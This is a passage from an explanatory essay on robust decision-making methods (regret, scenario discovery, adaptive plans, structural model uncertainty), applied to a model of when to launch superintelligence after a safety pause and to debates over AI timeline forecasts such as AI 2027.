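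In the pause decision, the options are the two pauses, the uncertainties are P0 and k, the relationship is the formula for V, and the measure is life-years per person. Framing can already expose a disagreement. Someone who cares about future generations would add the risk of catastrophe as a second measure, and the long pause has the lower risk in every future.

### Regret

RDM often measures performance by regret, which is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best available option would have done. With two options, the short pause has a regret of D when D is positive, the long pause has a regret equal to the size of D when D is negative, and regret is otherwise zero.

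The largest regrets therefore occur at the two extremes of D in the box, and are 151 life-years for the short pause and 194 for the long one. The minimax-regret rule, proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the short pause.

That result doesn't depend on probabilities, but it depends heavily on the ends of the ranges. If the top of the range for P0 is 45% instead of 40%, the largest regret for the short pause rises to 197 and the rule switches to the long pause. With the range of 5% to 50% from the one-at-a-time test, the largest regrets are 242 for the short pause and 204 for the long.

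Analysts therefore often count the futures in which an option's regret is small. If small means at most 100 life-years, the short pause has small regret in about 97% of the box and the long pause in about 48%. A single extreme future has much less influence on this count, but the count depends on how the analyst samples the box.

### Scenario discovery

Suppose we count the short pause as a failure whenever the long one would have been better. It then fails in about 16% of the box, and the failures would form a curved patch on a plot of the sampled futures. With ten parameters nobody could draw that plot, so the analyst needs a short description of where the failures are. A common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with the whole box and repeatedly trims a thin slice from one edge, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures in the rest. The result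 is a smaller box, which people can read as a scenario.

Two numbers show how good the description is. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside it. Density is the share of the futures inside it that are failures. For the short pause, with uniform sampling, three possible descriptions are:

| Initial risk P0 | Yearly rate of progress k | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.234 | 0.05 to 0.94 | 100% | 66% |
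| above 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.75 | 82% | 91% |
| above 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.64 | 56% | 100% |

The top row is the smallest box that contains every failure, yet the short pause is still the better choice in a third of the futures inside it. This is because the box limits each parameter separately, while the real boundary depends on both together. When k is 0.27, the short pause fails once P0 passes 0.234, but that threshold rises to 0.37 when k is 0.06 and to 0.38 when k is 0.9. A future with P0 = 0.25 and k = 0.8 meets both conditions in the top row, but the short pause is better there by 60 life-years.

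Trimming the corners raises density but lowers coverage. An analyst who wants to warn a decision-maker of every possible failure should report the top row. The middle row may be more useful to a decision-maker who will act on the warning, because its warnings are right nine times out of ten.

All three rows show that the short pause fails when the risk starts fairly high and safety work makes steady but unspectacular progress. The corner test could not have identified these conditions, and the 16% from sampling does not identify them either.

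### How likely the failures would have to be

The fourth step uses probabilities. In the futures that fit the top row, the long pause is better by about 25 life-years on average. In the rest of the box, it is worse by about 119. The long pause therefore has the higher expected value only if the chance of the scenario is above 82%, so parties who put that chance at 30% and 70% can both accept the short pause.

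The 82% figure assumes that all futures inside the scenario have equal weight, and likewise all those outside it. It also applies only to one description of the scenario. For the narrower scenario in the bottom row, the long pause is ahead by 80 life-years inside and behind by 99 outside, and the break-even chance is 55%. An analyst who reports either figure has to say exactly which scenario it refers to.

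### A better option

So far, every test has compared a one-year pause with an eight-year pause. In the fifth step, the parties can question these options. The simplest addition is a fixed three-year pause. The next table compares it with the original options and an adaptive plan. Regret is now relative to the best of the three fixed pauses.

| Option | Largest regret | Average over the box, compared with the short pause |
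|---|---|---|
| Launch after one year | 151 | 0 |
| Launch after three years | 57 | +29 |
| Launch after eight years | 194 | −83 |
| Review after one year, then launch or wait until year eight | 118 | +9 |

The three-year pause has the highest average outcome, and its maximum regret is by far the lowest. Its worst future combines low risk with almost no safety progress, where the two extra years bring almost no benefit. None of the earlier methods was wrong about the two original pauses, but an analyst could have spent months comparing them while a better option was missing from the list.

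An adaptive plan names a first action, something to monitor, and a response to what the monitoring finds. In the last row of the table, the decision-maker pauses for a year, measures safety progress, and then either launches or continues to year eight. If r is the risk that remains after the first year, continuing is better when

r > 212.9 / (1365.4 − 1146.2·e^(−7k))

The rule needs both the remaining risk and the rate of progress:

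| P0 | k | Risk after one year | Risk needed to justify waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 7.4% | 15.6% | launch |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 27.3% | 18.3% | continue |
| 0.4 | 0.005 | 39.8% | 82% | launch |

In the last row, the model's recommended plan launches at a risk of almost 40%. It does so because waiting seven more years would reduce that risk by only 1.4 percentage points, and the model counts only the life-years of people now alive.

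With accurate measurements, this plan matches the better of the two original pauses in every future. It still does worse on average than a fixed three-year pause, because it allows a launch only in year one or year eight. Reviewing every year and launching when further waiting no longer helps removes this limit. If every review is accurate, no fixed pause in the table beats the yearly-review plan in any future.

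Bostrom reaches a similar result with a more detailed model. The true risk at the start of testing is one of seven values from 1% to 99%, which the decision-maker considers equally likely. The system takes a new safety test each time safety work cuts the risk by another 20%, and its chance of failing equals the risk at that moment. Bostrom calculates the best response to each possible run of results. The system launches early if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, which a fixed launch date would not allow. Even these weak tests raise expected utility, though only by a small percentage.

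His calculation finds the best policy for one set of starting probabilities. An RDM analyst would run that policy with many sets, including some in which the tests are worse than the decision-maker believes, and look for the conditions under which it fails.

### When the measurement is poor

The decision-maker can't measure k directly. They would have to infer it from test results and expert judgement, and could overestimate or underestimate it. Suppose that P0 is 0.4 and k is 0.27, but the review estimates k at 1. The remaining risk then seems to be 14.7%, just under the level that justifies waiting, so the plan calls for launching. The real risk is about 30%, and the mistake results in a loss of 151 life-years per person.

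To estimate roughly how accurate the review must be, suppose it gives the wrong answer equally often in every future. The plan that can continue only to year eight then beats the short pause, on average over the box, only if the error rate is below about 9%. The threshold is low because correct decisions to wait help in just 16% of futures, while mistaken ones can do damage in the other 84%. Real errors would probably be less harmful than this, because a review is most likely to go wrong when the options are nearly equal.

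The decision-maker could not detect this problem from the largest regret. If they ignored the review and tossed a coin to choose between the original pauses, their expected regret would never exceed 97 life-years, compared with 151 for the short pause. But on average over the box, tossing the coin is worse than the short pause by about 42 life-years. A low largest regret is therefore not evidence that a measurement is useful.

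The pause rule also requires precise risk estimates in the range where tests may be least able to provide them. At moderate and fast rates of progress, the decision depends on whether the remaining risk is above or below about 16% to 18%. The tests in Bostrom's model usually cannot distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 20%. A system passes a single test with probability 90% in the first case and 80% in the second, so a pass is only weak evidence that the risk is 10% rather than 20%.

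Even an accurate measurement of safety progress in the first year can be a poor guide to the next seven. Bostrom expects rapid progress once researchers have the actual system to study, followed by a slowdown as they run out of tractable problems. With a P0 of 0.4 and a first-year k of 0.8, the risk remaining after that year is 18%. If progress continued at the first-year rate, waiting until year eight would gain 32 life-years, but if it stopped, waiting would lose 174. Frequent reviews limit how long such a mistake can last. With another review in year two, the decision-maker would see that progress had stopped and could launch then, losing 27 life-years.

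They also make it possible to keep postponing the launch indefinitely. Bostrom warns that people may think "not today" each time the launch date arrives. He also stresses that tests are useful only if those in charge are willing and able to act on the results. A company under commercial pressure might launch after a failed test, and a regulator who fears blame might keep waiting after a series of passes. An analyst can account for such departures from the rule in the second step by running the plan with decision-makers who follow it only some of the time.

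### RDM and info-gap analysis on one climate problem

*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) applied RDM and info-gap analysis to the same decision about greenhouse gas emissions. It compared four strategies in 2,662 futures, each defined by four uncertain components. The paper used a version of DICE, a widely used economic model of climate change, modified so that a major ocean current in the North Atlantic could collapse at great economic cost if carbon dioxide passed an unknown threshold. Decision-makers in the model could learn about the threshold over time.

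The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. This is reassuring, since both represent uncertainty as a set of plausible futures and are used to find strategies that are insensitive to it. Hall and colleagues note that the methods differ in the order of their steps and in how they treat gains and losses and imprecise probabilities.

Such differences can matter in the pause decision. With a requirement of 1,100 life-years, info-gap analysis favours the long pause, while minimax regret favours the short one. Much of this disagreement comes from the measure of success. If an RDM analyst replaces regret with a count of the futures in which each pause reaches 1,100 life-years, the long pause is also ahead under uniform sampling.

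Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) attacks the prepublication version of the study. He argues that with only four strategies and 2,662 futures, the team could have checked every result directly, so a method that works outwards from an estimate had no purpose. This is a fair point about choosing a climate strategy, although a small problem is also a sensible place to compare two methods. He also could not check the results, because the paper did not specify the function that scored the strategies. When he asked for it, the first author replied that a computer program described elsewhere generated the scores. To check the results, an outsider would have needed the 2,662 scores for each strategy, which would fit in a spreadsheet.

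Sniedovich also objects to the paper's statement that neither method gives a strict ranking of options. He quotes Ben-Haim and others who present info-gap analysis as giving one. The statement fits RDM better, because RDM's developers have generally said that it shows decision-makers the important trade-offs and leaves the choice to them.

### Whether counting futures smuggles in probabilities

RDM's developers nevertheless recommend choosing an option that does reasonably well over a wide range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad raise two challenges to this standard.

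The first objection is that to say one option succeeds in a "wider" range of futures than another, the analyst needs a way to measure how large a set of futures is, and such a measure looks very much like a probability. RDM is supposed to help when nobody can justify one. The method's origins add to the suspicion, because it draws on a rule by the operations researcher Martin Starr that chooses the option that is best under the largest number of probability distributions, and Starr explicitly gave all the distributions equal probability.

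Assigning probabilities to the distributions themselves doesn't avoid the difficulty. Suppose one distribution puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and another at 30%, and the analyst gives each a 50% chance of being correct. By an argument that goes back to Savage, the analyst has in effect assigned a single risk of 20%.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. Savage's argument assumes that exactly one of the distributions is correct. Some philosophers think that weak evidence does not support any single distribution, and that the right response is to hold the whole set. The share of the set that favours an option is then not the probability that the option is best. Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that everyone will find this persuasive, because advocates of RDM often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct distribution exists. The reply fails when analysts count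 futures instead of distributions, as they usually do, because exactly one future will happen.

For the pause decision, the challenge applies to only some of the results. The share of the box with small regret, the coverage and the density all change with the sampling rule. The boundary between success and failure and the largest regret do not change as long as the ranges stay the same. An analyst can therefore report the boundary without assuming any probabilities and let the parties supply their own. The challenge does apply if the analyst then calls one option the most robust because it succeeds in the most futures, since that count depends on the sampling rule.

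### Why good enough should be enough

The second challenge is to justify counting the futures in which an option does reasonably well, rather than those in which it does best, as Starr's rule does. Because Starr's rule is also a way to seek robustness, a concern for robustness does not by itself require settling for good enough.

Simon's original argument for satisficing does not fill the gap. He imagined a person who examines options one at a time and saves effort by stopping at the first acceptable one. That may justify limiting the number of futures or options in an RDM study, but once the study has results for all the options, stopping early saves no effort. The philosopher Michael Slote defends a bolder view, that a person may knowingly choose less than the best even when the best requires no extra sacrifice. Taken alone, this could permit an option that is worse than another in every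 respect. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that RDM can avoid this by treating "good enough" as a minimum and choosing among the acceptable options on other grounds.

Their own defence comes from voting theory and treats each probability distribution as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter names one favourite, as in most national elections, while under RDM's standard each approves every option it finds acceptable. Suppose that a combined tax and subsidy wins with 60% of the vote, against 40% for a tax alone. If someone adds a second combined policy with a larger subsidy and the 60% split evenly between the two, each gets 30% and the tax alone wins, though no voter has changed their mind about it. With approval voting, most supporters of one combined policy would approve of both, and one of them would still win.

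This is an advantage in RDM because the fifth step keeps adding options that resemble existing ones. But the advantage depends on where the analyst sets the standard for approval. If the standard is so high that each voter approves only its favourite, the two systems give the same result.

Mogensen and Thorstad also argue against defining "good enough" by regret, although RDM studies often do so. The pause model illustrates one difficulty. At the best estimates, the short pause has no regret when the long pause is the only alternative, but it has a regret of 23 life-years when the three-year pause is added. If the limit were 20, adding that option would make the short pause unacceptable even though its own results were the same. A requirement based on each plan's own life-years would not have this problem.

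There is little evidence on whether the method leads to better decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad observe that existing evaluations look at how people use and perceive the tools today. The long-run results of decisions about climate or AI will not be known for decades.

### Use in AI governance

Several authors have recommended RDM for AI policy. Reddel wrote the most detailed introduction, the series *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, for AI governance researchers who want to add simulation to their methods. He proposes models in which companies, regulators and users act by their own rules, and outlines one for fairness in AI systems and another for existential risk. He describes the outlines as rough and preliminary. They list the kinds of agents and policies a model might contain, but give no results about any policy.

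*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what to do when prevention fails. It recommends RDM as an alternative to planning from contested forecasts, and proposes a public registry of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority in charge would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. These filings would be adaptive plans in the sense used here, and an analyst could test them in a model, but the registry itself is an institution, not a simulation. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) also names RDM as one way for governments to decide which emergency capabilities to build when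 they cannot afford all of them.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends several parts of the method: using forecasts to construct scenarios, preparing for a range of futures, and agreeing in advance on what would make planners reconsider. Its suggested triggers include AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. These are much easier to observe than k, though it is less clear how a planner should translate them into a remaining risk.

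These works argue for the approach but do not show that a particular AI policy succeeds or fails under specific conditions. There does not yet seem to be a full RDM study of an AI policy, with a published model, a set of futures and a description of the failures. Bostrom's paper is closer in one respect, because he runs models and calculates how a policy should respond to evidence, but he looks for the best policy under stated probabilities, not for the conditions that would make it fail.

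Climate researchers started with better models and data than AI analysts have. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) applies a robust decision-making framework to established models of the climate and the economy. Robalino and Lempert could discard any future in which their model failed to reproduce fifty years of economic growth and energy use. AI analysts have no comparable record for superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues also report that the field has few independent forecasting models, and that outside researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them or test them against other assumptions.

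The shortage of validated models only partly explains the delay, since RDM does not depend on accurate predictions. The pause model has two uncertain parameters and runs in a fraction of a second, yet it was enough to identify a specific weakness in the short pause and a better option than either of the original two. A useful first study for a government could be nearly as small, as long as the people who disagree about a pause help choose the options, the ranges and the measures of success.

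## When the model itself is wrong

So far the tests have mostly changed the numbers in the pause model. They have barely changed which causes it includes or how those causes combine, and nearly every result has been in life-years. Changing the causes, how they combine, or the unit of measurement can reverse the choice across the whole box, including places where no value of P0 or k would.

### Why a sweep cannot find a missing cause

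The pause model has no term for a rival developer, so the analyst has in effect set the rival's chance of launching to zero without listing that as an assumption. Including the rival gives the model three parameters instead of two, and the original box is the slice of the larger one where that chance is zero. Extra runs of the original model all fall on that slice, however well the analyst spreads them.

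A wrong equation does similar damage. In the pause model, k is always positive, so waiting can never make a launch more dangerous. But Bostrom describes a scenario in which hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, and AI could then advance explosively when the pause ends, with more risk than steady progress would have brought. No value of k in the box can represent a risk that rises with time. Varying P0 and k also can't test the objective, because they determine how many life-years each pause produces but not whether life-years are the right thing to count.

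Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that pessimistic inputs will not make up for such gaps, even if analysts use the most extreme values and model assumptions that fit the known data. They say an estimate of a threat also has to allow for errors in the theory, the model and the calculations. One of their examples is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Its designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15, and the fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat. The designers had left out the reactions of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy, and using wider ranges for the reactions they did include would not have corrected that omission.

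Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is a similar case. He calculated 20 to 40 million years from the planet's temperature and the rate at which it conducts heat. He did not include heat from radioactive decay, because nobody yet knew of it. The accepted figure is now about 4.5 billion years, more than a hundred times the top of his range.

### The chance that the argument is unsound

Ord and colleagues suggest treating a published risk estimate as conditional. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The report gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument holds. The probability a decision-maker needs is

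P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The reader's total estimate is then about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

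Ord and colleagues divide soundness into three parts: an adequate theory, an adequate model derived from it, and correct calculations. If the calculations are independent of the other two, the chance that the argument is sound is

P(A) = P(theory adequate) · P(model adequate, given the theory) · P(calculations correct)

Small chances of error add up over the steps of an argument. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States had about 30 steps and concluded that the yearly risk of creating a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument. It used the Earth's survival as evidence of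 safety, although nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still very low.

The formula matters most for tiny probabilities. If the estimate is 10%, adding one in a hundred thousand makes no practical difference. For very high estimates, doubt about the argument lowers the probability.

With P0 at 0.2 and k at 1, the pause model gives a risk of only 0.007% after eight years. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is unsound, in which case the risk would be 20% whether launch comes after one year or eight. The eight-year risk then rises to 2.0%, about 300 times the original figure, while the one-year risk rises only from 7.4% to 8.6%. D moves from −113 to −118 life-years, so the choice stays the same despite the large change in the eight-year forecast. But both the 10% and the 20% are made up. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that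 P(X|not A), the 20% in this example, is usually the hardest term to estimate, and the formula doesn't show which flaw to look for.

### A rival who does not pause

Bostrom discusses rivals at length but leaves them out of his equations. He warns that a pause could push development underground or towards less scrupulous developers. A leading company can pause alone only until a competitor catches up, and he estimates that current leads are a few months. His equations treat timing as if someone could choose the launch date. He accepts that nobody has such control, which is one of his reasons for saying that the analysis does not by itself support any policy.

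To add a rival to the running example, let h be the yearly rate at which the rival launches if nobody else has. Assume that the rival has done none of the safety work, so its launch carries the initial risk P0, and that a successful launch by the rival brings everyone the same long life. The value of planning to launch after T years is then

V(T) = (1 + h·(1 − P0)/m1) · (1 − e^(−(m0 + h)·T))/(m0 + h) + e^(−(m0 + h)·T) · (1 − P0·e^(−k·T))/m1

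The factor e^(−(m0 + h)·T) is the chance that, after T years, a person is still alive and the rival has not launched. The first term adds up the years people live before any launch and the life they can expect if the rival launches during the wait. The second term covers the planned launch, as before. When h is zero, the formula reduces to the original one.

With h at 0.1, the rival has a 9.5% chance of launching within one year and a 55% chance within eight. At P0 = 0.35 and k = 0.25, the value of the short pause falls slightly, from 994 to 985 life-years, but the value of the long pause falls from 1,099 to 956. D drops from +105 to −29, so the short pause is now better. At this point in the box, the short pause becomes better once the rival's yearly rate passes about 7%. With h at 0.1, the short pause is also better everywhere else in the box, where the highest D is −6.

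This result depends on what kind of rival the analyst adds. Suppose the safety research is public and the rival uses all of it, so a launch in year five carries the risk reached by year five. With the same 10% rate, D is +89 and the long pause wins again. An analyst who reports only that the model "includes competition" leaves out the assumption about the rival that determines the result.

The original formula can also produce the right values for the wrong reason. Without a rival, P0 = 0.30 and k = 0.07 would give the two pauses almost exactly the same 985 and 956 life-years that they have with one. That point is inside the box, so a sweep could include it. But the analyst would blame slow safety research and might recommend funding more of it, when the real problem was the rival and an agreement to pause together might have done more.

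### Survival instead of life-years

Bostrom's standpoint leaves out possible future generations. He notes that most earlier research counted them, including his own 2003 paper, which showed that even very long delays could in theory be best if they lowered existential risk. His choice fills a gap in the literature, but his critics have pointed out that it also excludes what many supporters of a pause care about most.

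Suppose the decision-maker wants to maximise humanity's chance of survival and there is no other extinction risk. The chance of surviving a launch after T years is 1 − P0·e^(−k·T), so the long pause is ahead by

P0·(e^(−k) − e^(−8k))

This is positive whenever P0 and k are positive. The long pause wins everywhere in the same box, by 0.3 to 26 percentage points.

It would pass every test in the earlier sections, but the result gives little support to an eight-year pause in particular, because the same rule ranks sixteen years above eight and a century above sixteen years. The model includes no other danger and gives no weight to the people who die in the meantime, so waiting has no downside. But if humanity also faces a yearly extinction risk of more than about 1.1% until a successful launch removes it, the short pause gives the better chance of survival at the best estimates. At the corner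 where P0 is 0.1 and k is 0.005, a yearly risk of about 0.05% is enough.

The next table combines the two changes, with no background extinction risk. A positive D favours the long pause. The last column assumes uniform sampling.

| Measure of success | Rival | D at P0 = 0.2, k = 1 | D at P0 = 0.35, k = 0.25 | Share of the box favouring the long pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years | none | −113 | +105 | 16% |
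| Life-years | 10% a year | −164 | −29 | 0% |
| Chance of survival | none | +7.4 points | +22.5 points | 100% |
| Chance of survival | 10% a year | −2.5 points | +6.6 points | 34% |

The last row does not follow from the two single changes, since one makes the short pause win everywhere and the other makes the long pause do so. With both changes, the initial risk no longer affects which pause is better, and the long pause wins whenever k is below about 0.68. If safety work is faster than that, most of the benefit comes in the first year, and waiting longer mainly gives the rival more time to launch.

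### A forecast that ignored its starting point

Some published AI forecasts also have structural problems. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, came with a model of when AI would outperform the best human programmers at every coding task while working faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extrapolated the "time horizon" of AI systems, the length of the tasks they can complete reliably, measured by how long the tasks take people. That version gave 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

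If the first doubling takes T0 months, the next takes 0.9·T0, the one after that 0.81·T0, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then take

T0·(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = T0/0.1

so with a T0 of 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The starting horizon does not appear in the formula. (The full model reached the end sooner, because it also assumed that AI would speed up AI research.)

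A reader tested this by changing the starting horizon in the published code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median arrival date was still 2035, and the most common date was 2026. On the curve above, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon takes about 44 months to reach 15 minutes, then one more month to reach infinity. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the change would have added more than 13 years.

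The forecast barely responded to the starting horizon because of how the curve was structured. An analyst who saw only an ordinary table of sensitivity results could have concluded that the starting horizon hardly mattered and called the forecast robust to extreme values of it. When a result barely responds to an input that obviously ought to matter, the analyst should look for the reason in the equations.

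The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends the curve against its best-known critic, the pseudonymous titotal. The project agrees that the date when the curve reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the rate at which doublings speed up. But it argues that an analyst who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, which shifts the whole curve later, because it thinks the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. With the figures above, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would take about 16 years to double its horizon for the first time and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

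This objection is reasonable, since the test changed one parameter and ignored its link to another, but it doesn't settle whether the curve is right. The authors' main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite time horizon, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. That supports a curve that eventually reaches infinity, but not this particular curve or the date when it does so. They say they chose a simple function and had not spent much time on the choice, though they now think that faster-than-exponential growth deserved more than 45% of the weight.

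They also corrected errors found by titotal and another critic, along with a few they found themselves. The corrections moved the median under one author's settings from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The model that replaced the old one, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), has a median of 2032, up from 2027 or 2028. Most of the difference came from a new treatment of how AI speeds up AI research, and the authors write that changes to the model had altered their views more than new data had. New evidence then led Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, to move his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

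### From a chain to a race

Alex Bates, who had applied sampling to Carlsmith's chain, changed the chain itself in a second essay. The original doesn't include the timing of its six steps. Bates objected that the order matters, because if researchers solve the problem of controlling AI before a catastrophe occurs, the later steps never happen. An unrelated disaster could also come before the AI catastrophe.

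He changed the calculation to ask which of three events would happen first: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a solution to the control problem, or an unrelated catastrophe. A computer drew a date for each event from his earlier survey, recorded which came first, and repeated this thousands of times. He held the probabilities of the steps at their averages so that any change in the result would come from the model's structure. The estimated risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

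Respondents' median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median date for a solution was 2060, so a model that used only these medians would always have the solution arrive too late. But about 20% of respondents expected the solution first, and the race gives their views some weight.

Some of the three-percentage-point drop went to unrelated disasters that now come first, so the lower figure doesn't mean the world is that much safer. Bates treated the solution as a single event that removes all risk, and he did not claim his model was better than Carlsmith's for every purpose. Critics can also restructure the chain to raise the estimate. If catastrophe is the default and several things must go right to prevent it, multiplying the probabilities of those successes gives a low chance of avoiding catastrophe, and so a high risk.

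### Turning structure into a parameter

An analyst can often apply the earlier tests to a structural choice by representing it as a number. In the pause model, that number is the rival's rate h. Setting h to zero gives the original equations, and sweeping it from 0 to 0.1 shows where the decision reverses. In the AI Futures Project's models, a growth factor d sets the shape of the time-horizon curve. Each doubling takes d times as long as the one before, so a d of 0.9 gives the curve that reaches infinity, 1 gives ordinary exponential growth, and values above 1 give slower growth.

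Sweeping such a parameter can show that the structural choice matters more than anything else in the model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing d alone could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, considered time horizons too poorly defined to determine d. Its own model doesn't use time horizons and has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

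But varying a parameter tests only one family of structures. Eli Lifland, another AI Futures author, estimated how much easier doublings become as tasks get longer, without checking in advance what his answers implied for d. His estimates implied a d of about 0.93 between tasks lasting hours and tasks lasting weeks, but about 0.7 between weeks and years. No constant d fits both, so if his intuitions are right, the true curve is outside the family and no sweep of d will produce it. Lifland and his coauthors tried other functions, found none that was both simple and a better fit, and kept the old one with a median d of 0.92.

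Some modeling choices, such as which of two equations to use, have no meaningful intermediate values. A corner test can still include such a choice as a switch that selects one equation at 0 and the other at 1. Treating the switch as a random input also requires deciding how often to select each equation, which amounts to putting weights on rival models.

An objective can become a parameter if the decision-maker accepts an exchange rate. Let W be the number of life-years per living person that humanity's survival is worth, in addition to the lives of people now alive. At the best estimates with no rival, the long pause loses 113 life-years per living person and adds 7.4 percentage points to the chance of survival, so it is the better choice if W is above about 1,530. That is slightly more than one extra 1,400-year life for each person alive today. Someone who cares about thousands of future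 generations would set W far higher, while someone who counts only living people would set it at zero. The calculation shows that they disagree about the pause because their values of W fall on opposite sides of 1,530, but it doesn't determine which W is right. It also doesn't cover people who refuse to trade the two values against each other at any rate.

### Testing the structure

A structural test begins with a list of the model's assumptions. For the pause model, the list would include a single decision-maker who can launch at any time, a catastrophe that kills everyone, a constant rate of safety progress, a constant death rate before launch, equal weight on every year of life, and no value on future generations. Next to each assumption, the analyst writes at least one alternative that an informed person might defend. Bostrom supplies several. Besides the uneven safety progress described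 earlier, his later models allow the death rate to change before launch. He also notes that a badly aligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

The analyst then replaces the assumptions one at a time and repeats the parameter tests for each new version, since a change that does nothing at the best estimates may reverse the choice elsewhere in the box. Testing changes in combination matters as much for assumptions as for parameters. In the simpler of Bostrom's models, where life after a successful launch is longer but no better than life now, adding a discount rate makes later launches more attractive. If life after launch is much better, discounting favours an earlier launch, because people lose more by waiting. An analyst who tested discounting only in the simpler model would miss this reversal.

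Seven assumptions with one alternative each give 128 possible models. If that is too many to run, the analyst can start with the original, the seven single changes and the 21 pairs, which is 29 models.

Model builders will struggle to find causes that did not occur to them, so the list also needs input from critics. Ord and colleagues recommend two teams that repeatedly criticise each other's work, one trying to assess the risk objectively and the other trying to show that it is real. The AI Futures Project paid $500 each to the two critics whose corrections moved its median by more than two years. Critics can help even more by building a complete rival model that others can run, because it shows how much their objection matters.

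Agreement between rival models is stronger evidence when the models are independent. METR's model, a simpler one developed from a larger model, has a median of late 2032 for the automation of more than 99% of AI research and development. METR concludes that the larger model's findings are fairly robust to simplification. But the two models use similar assumptions about future computing power. Both also leave out feedback from the wider economy, so any error from that omission would affect both.

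Even so, a structural difference between models can be harmless. METR's equation for combining labour and computing power allows unlimited research progress if computing power becomes infinite while the workforce stays the same. The AI Futures Project considers this implausible. METR replies that the ratio between computing power and labour changes only by a factor of 10 to 100 over the period that matters, too little for the choice of equation to have much effect.

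The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine near Geneva, came closer to real independence, because each argument covered the case in which the previous one failed. One analysis argued that any microscopic black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and ones made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth long ago without harming it. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

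To allow for the omissions that remain, the analyst can add a discrepancy term, an uncertain amount that represents the difference between the model's result and the truth. For a choice between two options, the term belongs on D, because an error that affects both pauses equally cancels out. The structural changes already made give a rough idea of its size. Adding the rival changed D by 52 life-years at the best estimates and by 134 at P0 = 0.35 and k = 0.25. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 100, the long pause has about a 13% chance of being the better choice at the best estimates, compared with no chance under the model alone. The standard deviation is a judgement. The term also cannot account for a different objective, such as the chance of survival, because it only represents error in the number of life-years.

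Lifland makes this kind of adjustment informally. The AI Futures Project reports that he moved his median for automated coding from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown limitations and mistakes, and for possible shortages of training data. He had similarly moved the *AI 2027* model's date from December 2028 to 2030, and later thought the adjusted date looked more accurate.

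Finally, the analyst compares each version of the model with whatever data exist. One method is to run the model backwards and see whether it reproduces the past. When titotal did this with the *AI 2027* model, the results fitted the earlier record poorly. The AI Futures Project traced much of the problem to a bug, and fixing it moved the median by nine months. The pause model can't be tested this way as a whole, because there have been no superintelligence launches, but an analyst could still estimate h from how quickly competitors have matched earlier AI systems, and compare a constant k with the rate at which known safety failures have become rarer.

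Data can show that a model is wrong without showing which model is right. In the *AI 2027* dispute, two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted the measured time horizons almost equally well. One predicted that the time horizon would reach infinity by 2030, while the other predicted that it would still be a few months.

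## Averaging over several models

When several models fit the evidence about equally well, as the two time-horizon curves did, an analyst can keep them all and combine their results. The analyst gives each model a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and recommends the option with the highest weighted average value. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the weights.

### Bayesian model averaging

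In Bayesian model averaging, the analyst starts with an opinion about each model and adjusts it to the evidence. The analyst lists K models and gives each a prior weight, which is the probability that it is the true one, judged before looking at the data:

p(M1) + p(M2) + … + p(MK) = 1

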